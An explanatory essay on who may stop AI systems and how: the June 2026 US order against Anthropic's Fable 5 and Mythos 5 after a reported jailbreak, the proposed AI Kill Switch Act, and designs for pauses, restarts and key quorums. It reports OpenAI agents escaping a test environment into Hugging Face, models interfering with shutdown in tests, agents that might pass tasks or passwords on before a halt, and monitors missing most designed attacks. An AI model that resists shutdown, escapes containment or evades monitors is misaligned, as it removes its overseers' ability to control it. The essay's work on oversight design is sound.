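An engineer at an AI company can usually stop a model, even if nobody has told her whether she is allowed to. A government may have a legal right to order a stop, but the company's staff have to carry it out, and they may have no way of doing exactly what the order requires. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off some users of two models, and Anthropic cut off every user.

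### Authority and ability

*The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, separates four questions about the power to stop something: what people can technically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Installing a kill switch settles only the first question.

Even a working switch that anyone may use can go unused in an emergency. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went past for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21. McCluskey died ten days later.

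Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify each one using a protocol he had fixed in advance. The models recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. He kept 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80% of them.

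When a stop was feasible but didn't happen, the reason depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear authority to. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to stop them were mostly missing. Stops were more common among more autonomous systems.

The 80% figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because faults that are stopped early seldom reach the news or a database. Two language models trained on similar text may also misread an incident in the same way. The split between missing authority and missing means is more useful here than the total, because a new law can grant authority overnight but can't give a company the means to stop a system.

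Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

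Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials |
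| 12 June, 1 pm | By Anthropic's account, the government gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | The Commerce Department's directive arrives, with immediate effect |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

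Accounts of the warning differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the 1 pm call included no details of the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, said the White House asked Anthropic to take the models down itself within 24 hours. The two deadlines may come from different calls. Officials also needed about an hour and a quarter to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The directive applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. They could use the models only with a licence from the Commerce Department, which threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so obeying at once meant disabling both models for everyone, which it did about four and a half hours after the letter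 arrived. Officials had spent much of the day asking the company to take the models down, so the wider effect is unlikely to have surprised them.

### Was there a real emergency?

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account alongside Anthropic's. The administration was therefore objecting partly to Anthropic's conduct. A person familiar with its thinking told Axios that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic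 had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all of them already known. In its later tests, less capable models found the same flaws. One answer in Amazon's report also showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, cutting off Fable 5 denied an attacker very little, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought that the government had overreacted, but it was Anthropic that had shown her the report.

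On the published evidence, this looks more like a false stop than a necessary one. That judgement is provisional because the government never disclosed its specific finding and may have known more than it said. Its decision to lift the controls doesn't show that the stop was unnecessary, because by then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government could say its order had worked.

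### What the stop cost

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the number of people using the withdrawn model in the hundreds of millions. The loss also weakened the cyber defences of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CEPA, a think tank in Washington, concluded that an order meant to prevent cyber attacks had hurt the people who defend against them. The ban on foreign employees could also have been counterproductive because, as Rozenshtein points out, some of them might have been needed to fix the fault.

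Some of the harm may outlast the suspension. Five US senators warned in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that customers who can't predict when a model will disappear may avoid using American models for important work or switch to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, though share prices move for many reasons. The new filter, introduced as part of the repair, also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

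If a government acting alone got such a decision wrong, the effect could be large. This order removed a product worldwide for more than two weeks, whereas the engineer in the earlier examples might halt a legitimate job until the morning. One case can't show how often a government would make such a mistake.

### Objections to the process

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked what tests the department had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. Export law calls for consultation between agencies and a public notice before the government can control an emerging technology, so the law may already have required a second opinion. The members asked whether the department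 had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries, yet its order covered nearly all foreigners. The department also had to treat using the model as a kind of export, but a user who asks the model a question never receives its weights, and regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face but wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

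Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the White House used export control, "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had", only ten days after choosing a voluntary system of pre-release reviews. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

A government may not need an order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and only voluntary agreements backed the request. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

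### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced a bill a month later to create a specific power to stop AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers models whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A strict reading of the revenue test could exclude a new model such as Fable 5, which had earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definition, or might count revenue from the company's older models.

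Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The emergency power would add the authority to order these actions, in the following sequence.

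First, the Secretary has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Other kinds need no casualties, and include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The incident must already have happened, so evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough for an order.

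The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before making this determination. The Secretary may then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company has to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm its compliance. The department then checks this, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.

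A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider it. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order if it files within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over a period as long as the June suspension. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so approval to restart a model would depend on the Secretary or the court.

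The bill would probably not have covered the events of June. Researchers had got around a safeguard, but nobody had died, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses.

That exclusion may make it harder to apply the bill to the incident that Lieu cites in its favour. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026) points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. Lieu presumably thinks the exclusion stopped applying once they left the controlled environment. A company facing an order could argue otherwise, and a court might take weeks to decide.

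Congress had not passed the bill, or any other general power to stop AI systems, when Perez revised his article on 4 October 2026.

### Why consultation isn't dual approval

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security alone decides whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither adviser has a veto, so the Homeland Security Secretary can shut a model down even if both think the alarm is false, and neither can order a stop if the Homeland Security Secretary hesitates. The bill therefore creates neither a two-person rule nor an either-may-stop rule.

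The advice may still be valuable. For example, the intelligence director might know that a foreign government had stolen a company's passwords and that the company's model was behaving normally. That information can prevent a false stop only if the Secretary listens.

Consultation can also cause some of the delay of dual approval without the same protection. The bill sets no deadline for the two officials to reply and doesn't specify whether the Secretary may go ahead if one of them can't be reached. A cautious legal adviser might want both conversations on record before anyone signs the order.

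Requiring the officials' consent instead would help prevent honest mistakes, since the Commerce Department has its own AI testers. It would do much less to prevent political abuse. The president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them, so a president who wanted to punish a company could get two signatures almost as easily as one.

### Powers in Europe and over other machines

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

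The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and can make any promises the company offers legally binding. The company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. No outside body has to consent. The Commission normally decides by a majority of its 27 members, which resembles a quorum rule, but it can delegate decisions to one of them. An order would apply only to the European market, so the model could keep running elsewhere.

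| Who orders the stop | Whose consent is needed first | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, as it acted in June 2026 | Nobody's outside the administration | In court, afterwards |
| US Secretary of Homeland Security, under the proposed Act | Nobody's, though two officials must be consulted | By petition to the same Secretary, or in court, while the order stays in force |
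| European Commission, under Article 93 | Nobody's outside the Commission | Normally in comments beforehand, then in court |

Regulators of other machines also tend to act alone. Perez describes how China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, after two crashes. The European regulator followed the next day and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after that. Each decided for itself, so the most worried regulator could act without persuading the others. The American order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The June directive set no such conditions for Anthropic, which is one reason the two sides had to negotiate its end in private.

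Some regulators have already stopped AI products. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models that it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. Because outsiders can't easily tell whether every copy of a model is gone, the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement. Regulators use these powers after an investigation, so they are poorly suited to stopping an AI agent that is already doing damage.

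Perez wants a law that also covers emergencies. He proposes that companies keep a working means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and that a public authority be able to order the firms that provide the underlying infrastructure to stop an agent. An order to a cloud company could stop a model even if its developer refused or couldn't be reached, but it might also stop other customers' work on the same machines.

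### Should a second authority have to agree?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 20 October 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name someone to give the order, but it is harder to decide whether that person should need anyone else's consent.

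The June order is a good argument for a check against error, because the main dispute was about facts that someone could have tested. A second body with its own engineers could have put Amazon's questions to other public models to see whether they gave the same answers. The calls officials received from five other companies were no substitute for such a test, because nobody has shown that those companies had their own evidence. If they were all repeating Amazon's findings, their calls added little to its warning.

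A shutdown power could also be abused for political reasons. Days before the order, Amodei had written that a power to block models would need protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* recounts that Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute, and that a federal judge had found the Pentagon's earlier attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the June shutdown partly to personality clashes. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American laboratory whenever someone reports a flaw. These accounts don't prove that the order was revenge, but a company can't easily tell a sincere order from a vindictive one if the same officials choose the evidence and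 make the decision.

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry most about the services that depend on a model. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure, and Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar argument. Both articles oppose the switch itself, so requiring a second signature would probably not satisfy these critics. It could still help with one part of the problem, since outsiders may not know what a running machine is keeping safe.

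In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the locomotive that had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. A second approver could have prevented this only if they knew how the brakes worked. For an AI model that helps to run hospitals, the approver with comparable knowledge would be someone from the health department, and another security official would add little.

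The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that persuading the right people to shut a system down could take hours or days, by which time it might be too late. It wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. Lieu makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for days. Perez, who wants both more power to shut systems down and more safeguards on that power, concludes that courts and agencies are worst equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

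Deadlock may be worse than delay because it can last indefinitely. The second authority's post might be vacant, or an official friendly with the company might withhold consent to protect it.

Courts can act as a second authority by reviewing a stop afterwards, which avoids delaying it, but this offers less protection than it appears to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the dispute. An appeals court later ruled that issuing the second order was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first.

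In June, a second authority need not have caused much delay. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the loss of Fable 5, and officials spent much of it on the phone trying to persuade Anthropic. A six-hour technical review would have lengthened that by about a quarter at most, and it could have taken place during the calls. The feared harm was misuse of the model, so a few more hours would probably have added little risk. Six hours would have been far too long if AI agents had been breaking into a new server every few minutes.

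## How can a shutdown rule get a second opinion without losing time?

A second opinion does not delay an emergency shutdown if the second person forms it after the system has stopped. Two people can also agree in advance on what one of them may stop alone. If a second approval must come before the shutdown, paging several colleagues at once makes it quicker to get.

Some of the few measurements of how quickly people use emergency stops come from blockchain finance, where programs hold customers' money and a thief can empty one within minutes. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 incidents in which somebody intervened. Fixed groups of key holders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes, while appointed councils took 60 to 90. These figures don't show how much time a second person adds, because some of the fixed groups needed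 one key and others several. The councils also contained more of the damage on average (54% against 38%), but they handled only nine of the incidents, which may have been easier.

### One person pauses, two approve the restart

One design lets the engineer on call halt the agent alone. The halt revokes the agent's credentials and saves its logs, and the agent stays stopped until two people approve a restart, as at a nuclear power station. The design suits any work that can wait until morning.

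The main weakness of requiring two people to approve a restart is that they may approve it without knowing what went wrong, as OpenAI's leaders did in July 2026. A company also needs to review restarts promptly, because an engineer who is unsure will be slower to stop the system if restarting it after a false alarm takes two days of meetings.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a signed record for restarting a halted agent. The system fills in the time, the cause of the halt, and digital fingerprints of the agent's logs and original permissions, which would reveal any later change to them. A named person then adds a decision, the reasons for it and its scope, and signs the whole record.

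The approvers can make one of three decisions. "Resume" allows one restart within the stated scope, "deny" permanently forbids the action, and "recalibrate" changes the agent's original permissions, which the system can't do for itself. A company can require several signatures on the same record. For the agent that strayed from its supplier records, the approvers might sign a "resume" limited to those records, with no access to the finance server. The signatures would prove who approved the restart, but not that the approvers had read the logs.

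A restart can also be partial. In December 2025 the operators of the Flow blockchain halted the whole network after someone created counterfeit tokens. According to Elem and Talmon, the operators then restored it for ordinary users while restricting 1,060 suspect addresses, less than 0.01% of all accounts.

### Small stops and large ones

A company can let one person make small, reversible stops and require two people to switch off a whole service. It has to list the possible stops in advance, along with what each would interrupt and how long staff would need to undo it. This suits a system where halting one task is harmless but halting everything would harm the customers who depend on it.

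Liqwid, a blockchain lending service, has a similar pair of controls. Since 2024, its core team has been able to use a single signature to halt transaction processing within 5 to 15 minutes if the service's price data fail. A separate group can also pause the service, but only with four signatures.

The main risk is that the small stop is too small. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief could still sign permission for an unfrozen account to move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. An AI agent might likewise have handed its task or a password to another agent before the engineer halted it. The rule should therefore let her widen the stop on her own if the small one hasn't worked within a few minutes.

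On average, though, narrow stops did no worse than broad ones in the incidents Elem and Talmon studied. Stops aimed at particular accounts or functions contained the damage in a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for stops that paused a whole service or network, and their average success was similar (43.5% against 40.4%). Staff may have chosen narrow stops for simpler attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that narrowing a stop makes it work better.

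Emergency shutdown powers can also expire. At Balancer, a blockchain exchange, the staff's power to pause each group of trading pools lasted only for a limited period. When thieves attacked in November 2025, staff paused the newer pools but could not pause the older ones, whose period had ended. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after a system has passed specific security tests, not on a fixed date.

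### Paging a larger group

If a shutdown needs a second approval beforehand, the engineer shouldn't have to depend on one named colleague. Suppose each colleague has a 70% chance of answering within five minutes, and they respond independently. If she pages five at once, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will answer in that time.

The company must also decide whose answer counts. If she and the first colleague to reply decide together, the error rates are the same as for dual approval. If all six people look at the alarm and any two can order a stop, the chance of a false stop rises from 0.25% to about 3.3%, using the earlier error rate of 5% per person. The calculated chance of a missed stop falls almost to zero, but this doesn't hold if all six rely on the same faulty monitor.

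This design suits a large shutdown that would be hard to reverse, if the harm is slow enough to allow a few minutes' wait. Its main weakness is that the first person to answer may know the least about the system. An engineer who wants a particular answer could also keep calling until somebody gives it, so the log should show everyone she asked.

A full vote would usually be too slow. *Privocracy* (2026) describes a system in which members vote on computer commands, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Even then, if a command normally needs approval from a share *t* of the members, the votes are first counted once a share 1 − (1 − *t*)/2 has voted. For a simple majority, that is three-quarters of the members, or six people in a group of eight. A quorum of two could act as soon as the second person agreed.

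### An automatic stop that two people can cancel

Monitoring software can stop the agent before paging staff, and keep it stopped unless two people agree that the alarm was false. If one of them is asleep, the agent stays off for longer, but the delay doesn't prolong the danger. This rule suits clear limits, such as a list of servers that an agent may contact, because software can check those reliably.

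The monitor is the weak point. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed for the test. The monitor caught only eight of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them. People therefore still need the power to stop an agent when no alarm has sounded.

A monitor that stops work too often may soon lead staff to approve restarts as automatically as the Therac-25's operators pressed "P". If 900 of 1,000 alarms are harmless, staff have to give 1,800 approvals, two for each restart.

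### Permission that runs out

An authority can give a system permission to run for a limited time and then decline to renew it, instead of sending an order to stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes this for AI chips. Its design adds a security module to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module can block the chip unless it has a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

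A chip that needs a licence to run stops by default if a cut cable or a sleeping official keeps permission from reaching it. The same failure would block an ordinary stop order and leave the system running.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how a simple version would work. The regulator sends the chip a small file containing the chip's identity, a permitted number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work), a serial number and the regulator's digital signature. The chip checks that the file is meant for it, that the signature is genuine and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number and runs until it has used up the permitted cycles.

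Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences at a random moment, the chip would run for another three days on average. An owner who had saved up spare licences could keep the chip running for longer. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving proof that the old ones have been used.

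The keep-alive signal that Mark Nitzberg described to Hall works in the same way but needs renewing every minute. It would stop a chip much sooner, but brief network faults would also cause false stops. If the server that sends the signals failed for ten minutes once a week, every chip would stop 52 times a year. A one-hour licence that chips renewed half an hour early would prevent all of these stops.

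When an AI system's permission runs out, it can be restricted rather than switched off completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that runs at reduced capacity once its licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always permitting a basic set of safe actions. For example, an ambulance service's system might keep answering calls but lose the ability to change its own software.

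The number of signatures a licence needs determines how many regulators it takes to stop the chip. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of them, so that a thief who steals one regulator's key can't issue licences. With three regulators, stopping the chip takes one refusal if all three must sign, two if two must sign, and three if one signature is enough.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a hidden flaw in a licence system could also let one group of countries restrict another group's chips. One remedy they discuss is to give each chip two security processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly override the other, but a fault in either processor would stop the chip.

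*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build the ability to halt AI development before they agree on whether to use it. But licences would not reach every copy of a model, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out that a system is much harder to shut down once it has spread to personal computers.

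CNAS estimated in 2024 that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years of work. Petrie thought a software update could add a weaker version within a year, though an owner with the right equipment might defeat it. American law does not yet require either. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. That act is about locating chips, not disabling them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose compulsory operating licences next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

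A company can use the idea without waiting for new chips. It can give its agents credentials that expire after 15 minutes and have a separate service renew them only while the monitoring is working.

| Design | Does the second opinion delay the stop? | Main failure | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person pauses, two approve the restart | No | Two people approve a restart without understanding the fault | Work that can wait |
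| One person for small stops, two for a whole service | Only for the largest stops | The small stop misses part of the danger | Services that customers depend on |
| Quorum from a larger on-call group | Yes, but usually by minutes | The first to answer knows too little | Large stops that are hard to reverse, when harm is slow |
| Automatic stop that two people can cancel | No | The monitor misses the danger, or staff cancel out of habit | Clear limits that software can check |
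| Permission that lapses unless renewed | No, but the stop waits for the permission to expire | A fault in the renewal system stops everything | Many machines, or an operator who may not obey an order |

### Splitting a key between three people

A computer can enforce a quorum by rejecting any order without a valid digital signature, if nobody can produce that signature alone. Shamir's method, described earlier for weapon codes, can split the signing key so that any two of three people can use it together.

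Here is an example with small numbers. The sums use a clock numbered 0 to 12, so 15 becomes 2. The secret key is 7. To make the shares, the company picks a random number, here 4, and gives each person 7 plus 4 times their own number.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (1) | 7 + 4 × 1 = 11 | 11 |
| Ben (2) | 7 + 4 × 2 = 15 | 2 |
| Cara (3) | 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 | 6 |

Ana and Ben can recover the key by doubling her share and subtracting his: 2 × 11 − 2 = 20, which is 7 on a 13-hour clock. Ana can't learn anything about the key from her share alone, because all 13 possible keys fit it equally well.

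They can also sign an order without putting the key together. Suppose a computer turns the text of the order into the number 5. Multiplying 5 by the key gives the signature, 35, which is 9 on the clock. Ana works out 5 × 2 × 11 = 110, which is 6 on the clock. Ben works out 5 × (−2) = −10, which is 3. They send only these results, which add up to 9, the correct signature. If Ben is away, Ana and Cara can also reach 9, using different multipliers.

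The toy version is not secure, because anyone who sees the order and the signature can calculate the key. To prevent this, real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long and mix a fresh random number into each signature.

A simpler method is to give each person their own complete key and have the computer count valid signatures. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses this method to approve software that robots install. Three signatures made the file 1,200 bytes instead of 457, but avoided the extra messages that split-key signing requires. Separate signatures also record who approved what, which helps in a later review.

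Other designs combine the two methods. In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), each member signs with an ordinary key and also uses a share of a split secret. A thief who steals only the signing keys can't authorise anything.

This cryptography is most useful to a company for approving restarts, cancelling automatic stops and shutting down a whole service. An ordinary pause should need only one person's key.

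### Protecting the stop itself

An attacker could forge a stop order to switch off a company's service, or a restart order to undo a necessary stop. Signatures prevent simple forgery, but an attacker might copy a genuine restart order from March and send it again in June. Fernandez's design therefore gives each event a unique number and rejects orders that are too old or reuse a number. In Fernandez's tests, the software caught all nine kinds of tampering, and none of 2,000 attempts with a single stolen key succeeded when two signatures were required.

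Those tests were largely simulated, and a real attacker may target the approvers' devices instead. In October 2024 thieves stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a blockchain lender, using compromised hardware wallets, which store people's signing keys. Radiant's council needed nearly two hours to pause the service everywhere.

Any change to the list of key holders should need approval from two people, and can wait for office hours. An insider who can add a friend to the list, or remove the people most likely to object, is more dangerous than one who can only cause false stops.

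In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown mechanism must not depend on the model's cooperation. Revoking an agent's credentials or cutting its network connection or power works without the agent obeying a message. The company should also keep the stop controls, and the accounts that operate them, on systems that the agents can't reach.

Adding key holders makes it more likely that enough of them will answer, but it also gives thieves more keys to steal. Suppose each holder has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year.

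| Signatures needed | Chance that enough people answer in ten minutes | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.001% |

In this example, requiring two of five keys is a good compromise for approving a restart. For a pause, one of five is better, because someone who steals a pause key can only cause a false stop.

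The figures assume that the holders' problems are unrelated. If all five use the same phone network, one outage can make them all unreachable, and if they log in through the same system, one break-in may expose all their keys. At least one holder should have another way to receive the call and sign the order.

### Could an AI be the second approver?

An AI system is attractive as a second approver because it is available at any hour and can read thousands of lines of logs much faster than a person can. However, it may miss too much.

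The figures from Anthropic's test imply that the monitor caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks in an average trial. Suppose an engineer recognises 90% of emergencies, an AI recognises 47%, and their errors are independent. If both have to approve a stop, they will miss about 58% of emergencies, compared with 10% for the engineer alone. If either can stop the system, they will miss only about 5%. The monitor might do better with ordinary faults, because the attacks were designed to test it, but an AI would have to be far more reliable before it should have a veto.

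The errors may not be independent either. An AI checker from the same family as the agent may accept the same bad argument. It may also rely on the agent's own account of what it was doing, which could be wrong or written to mislead. Using another company's model would probably reduce this dependence, but not if both models read the same incomplete log.

During the July incident, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models. If the approver had belonged to that family, it would also have been shut down and unable to approve anything.

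An AI can provide a useful second opinion. It could read the logs while the agent is paused and give its own diagnosis without seeing the engineer's. It could also be allowed to stop an agent, but not to block a person's stop, cancel an automatic one or approve a restart.

### A worked example of a rule

The example rule below is for a broadband company whose coding agents also run its customer service, answering messages, issuing refunds and booking repairs. A few customers have medical alarms that need a working connection, so switching off the whole service could put someone in danger.

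The company has prepared an "answer-only" mode, in which the agents can reply to customers and pass them to a person but can't change code, accounts or bookings.

| Action | Who may order it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Anyone who works with the agents, alone | Immediately, then tell the on-call engineer within 5 minutes |
| Stop all code changes and switch customer service to answer-only | The on-call engineer, alone | Immediately, then page the incident lead |
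| Switch off customer service | The on-call engineer and the duty service manager | The manager has 3 minutes to reply, after which the engineer may act alone |
| Switch off customer service when waiting would put customers or their data in immediate danger | The on-call engineer, alone | Immediately, while colleagues alert the night staff |
| Cancel an automatic stop | Any two of five key holders, one of them from security | None: the agents stay stopped until both sign |
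| Restart after any other stop, except a single agent's pause | The incident lead and a security engineer who did not order the stop | Review begins within 2 hours, with no automatic approval |
| Change the rule or the list of key holders | Two directors | In office hours |

If the manager objects to switching off the customer service system, it stays in answer-only mode and the incident lead has ten minutes to decide. If the lead doesn't respond in that time, the engineer may switch it off. The three-minute limit comes from the earlier calculation for fast harm.

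Suppose an alarm at 2.10 a.m. shows AI agents sending refunds that customers never requested. At 2.11 the engineer switches customer service to answer-only, which stops new refunds, and asks the manager whether to shut it down completely. The manager sees in the queue a customer whose medical alarm has lost its connection. At 2.13 he asks the engineer to leave the agents answering while he calls in two night staff. The second opinion prevented a dangerous, unnecessary shutdown, and no more refunds went out in the meantime.

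Before the restart, both approvers read the logs and each writes down the likely cause before comparing notes. The approvers then list what the agents may do again, starting with one customer in ten and leaving refunds off until somebody has found the fault. Their approval lapses after 24 hours unless both renew it. Restarting a single paused agent needs only the on-call engineer's approval, so staff won't hesitate to pause one that merely looks odd.

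Every engineer on the rota handles one staged alarm a month, and some of these alarms are harmless. With twelve engineers, that makes 144 drills a year. If most of the drills simulate real emergencies, the company will have a usable estimate within two years of how often its engineers fail to stop a system when they should. Once a quarter, a drill takes place at night without warning and includes handing customers over to human staff. The test agent in each drill ignores requests to stop, so staff find out whether the controls work without its cooperation. If a control fails, the agents may run only while staff are watching them, until that control passes another test.

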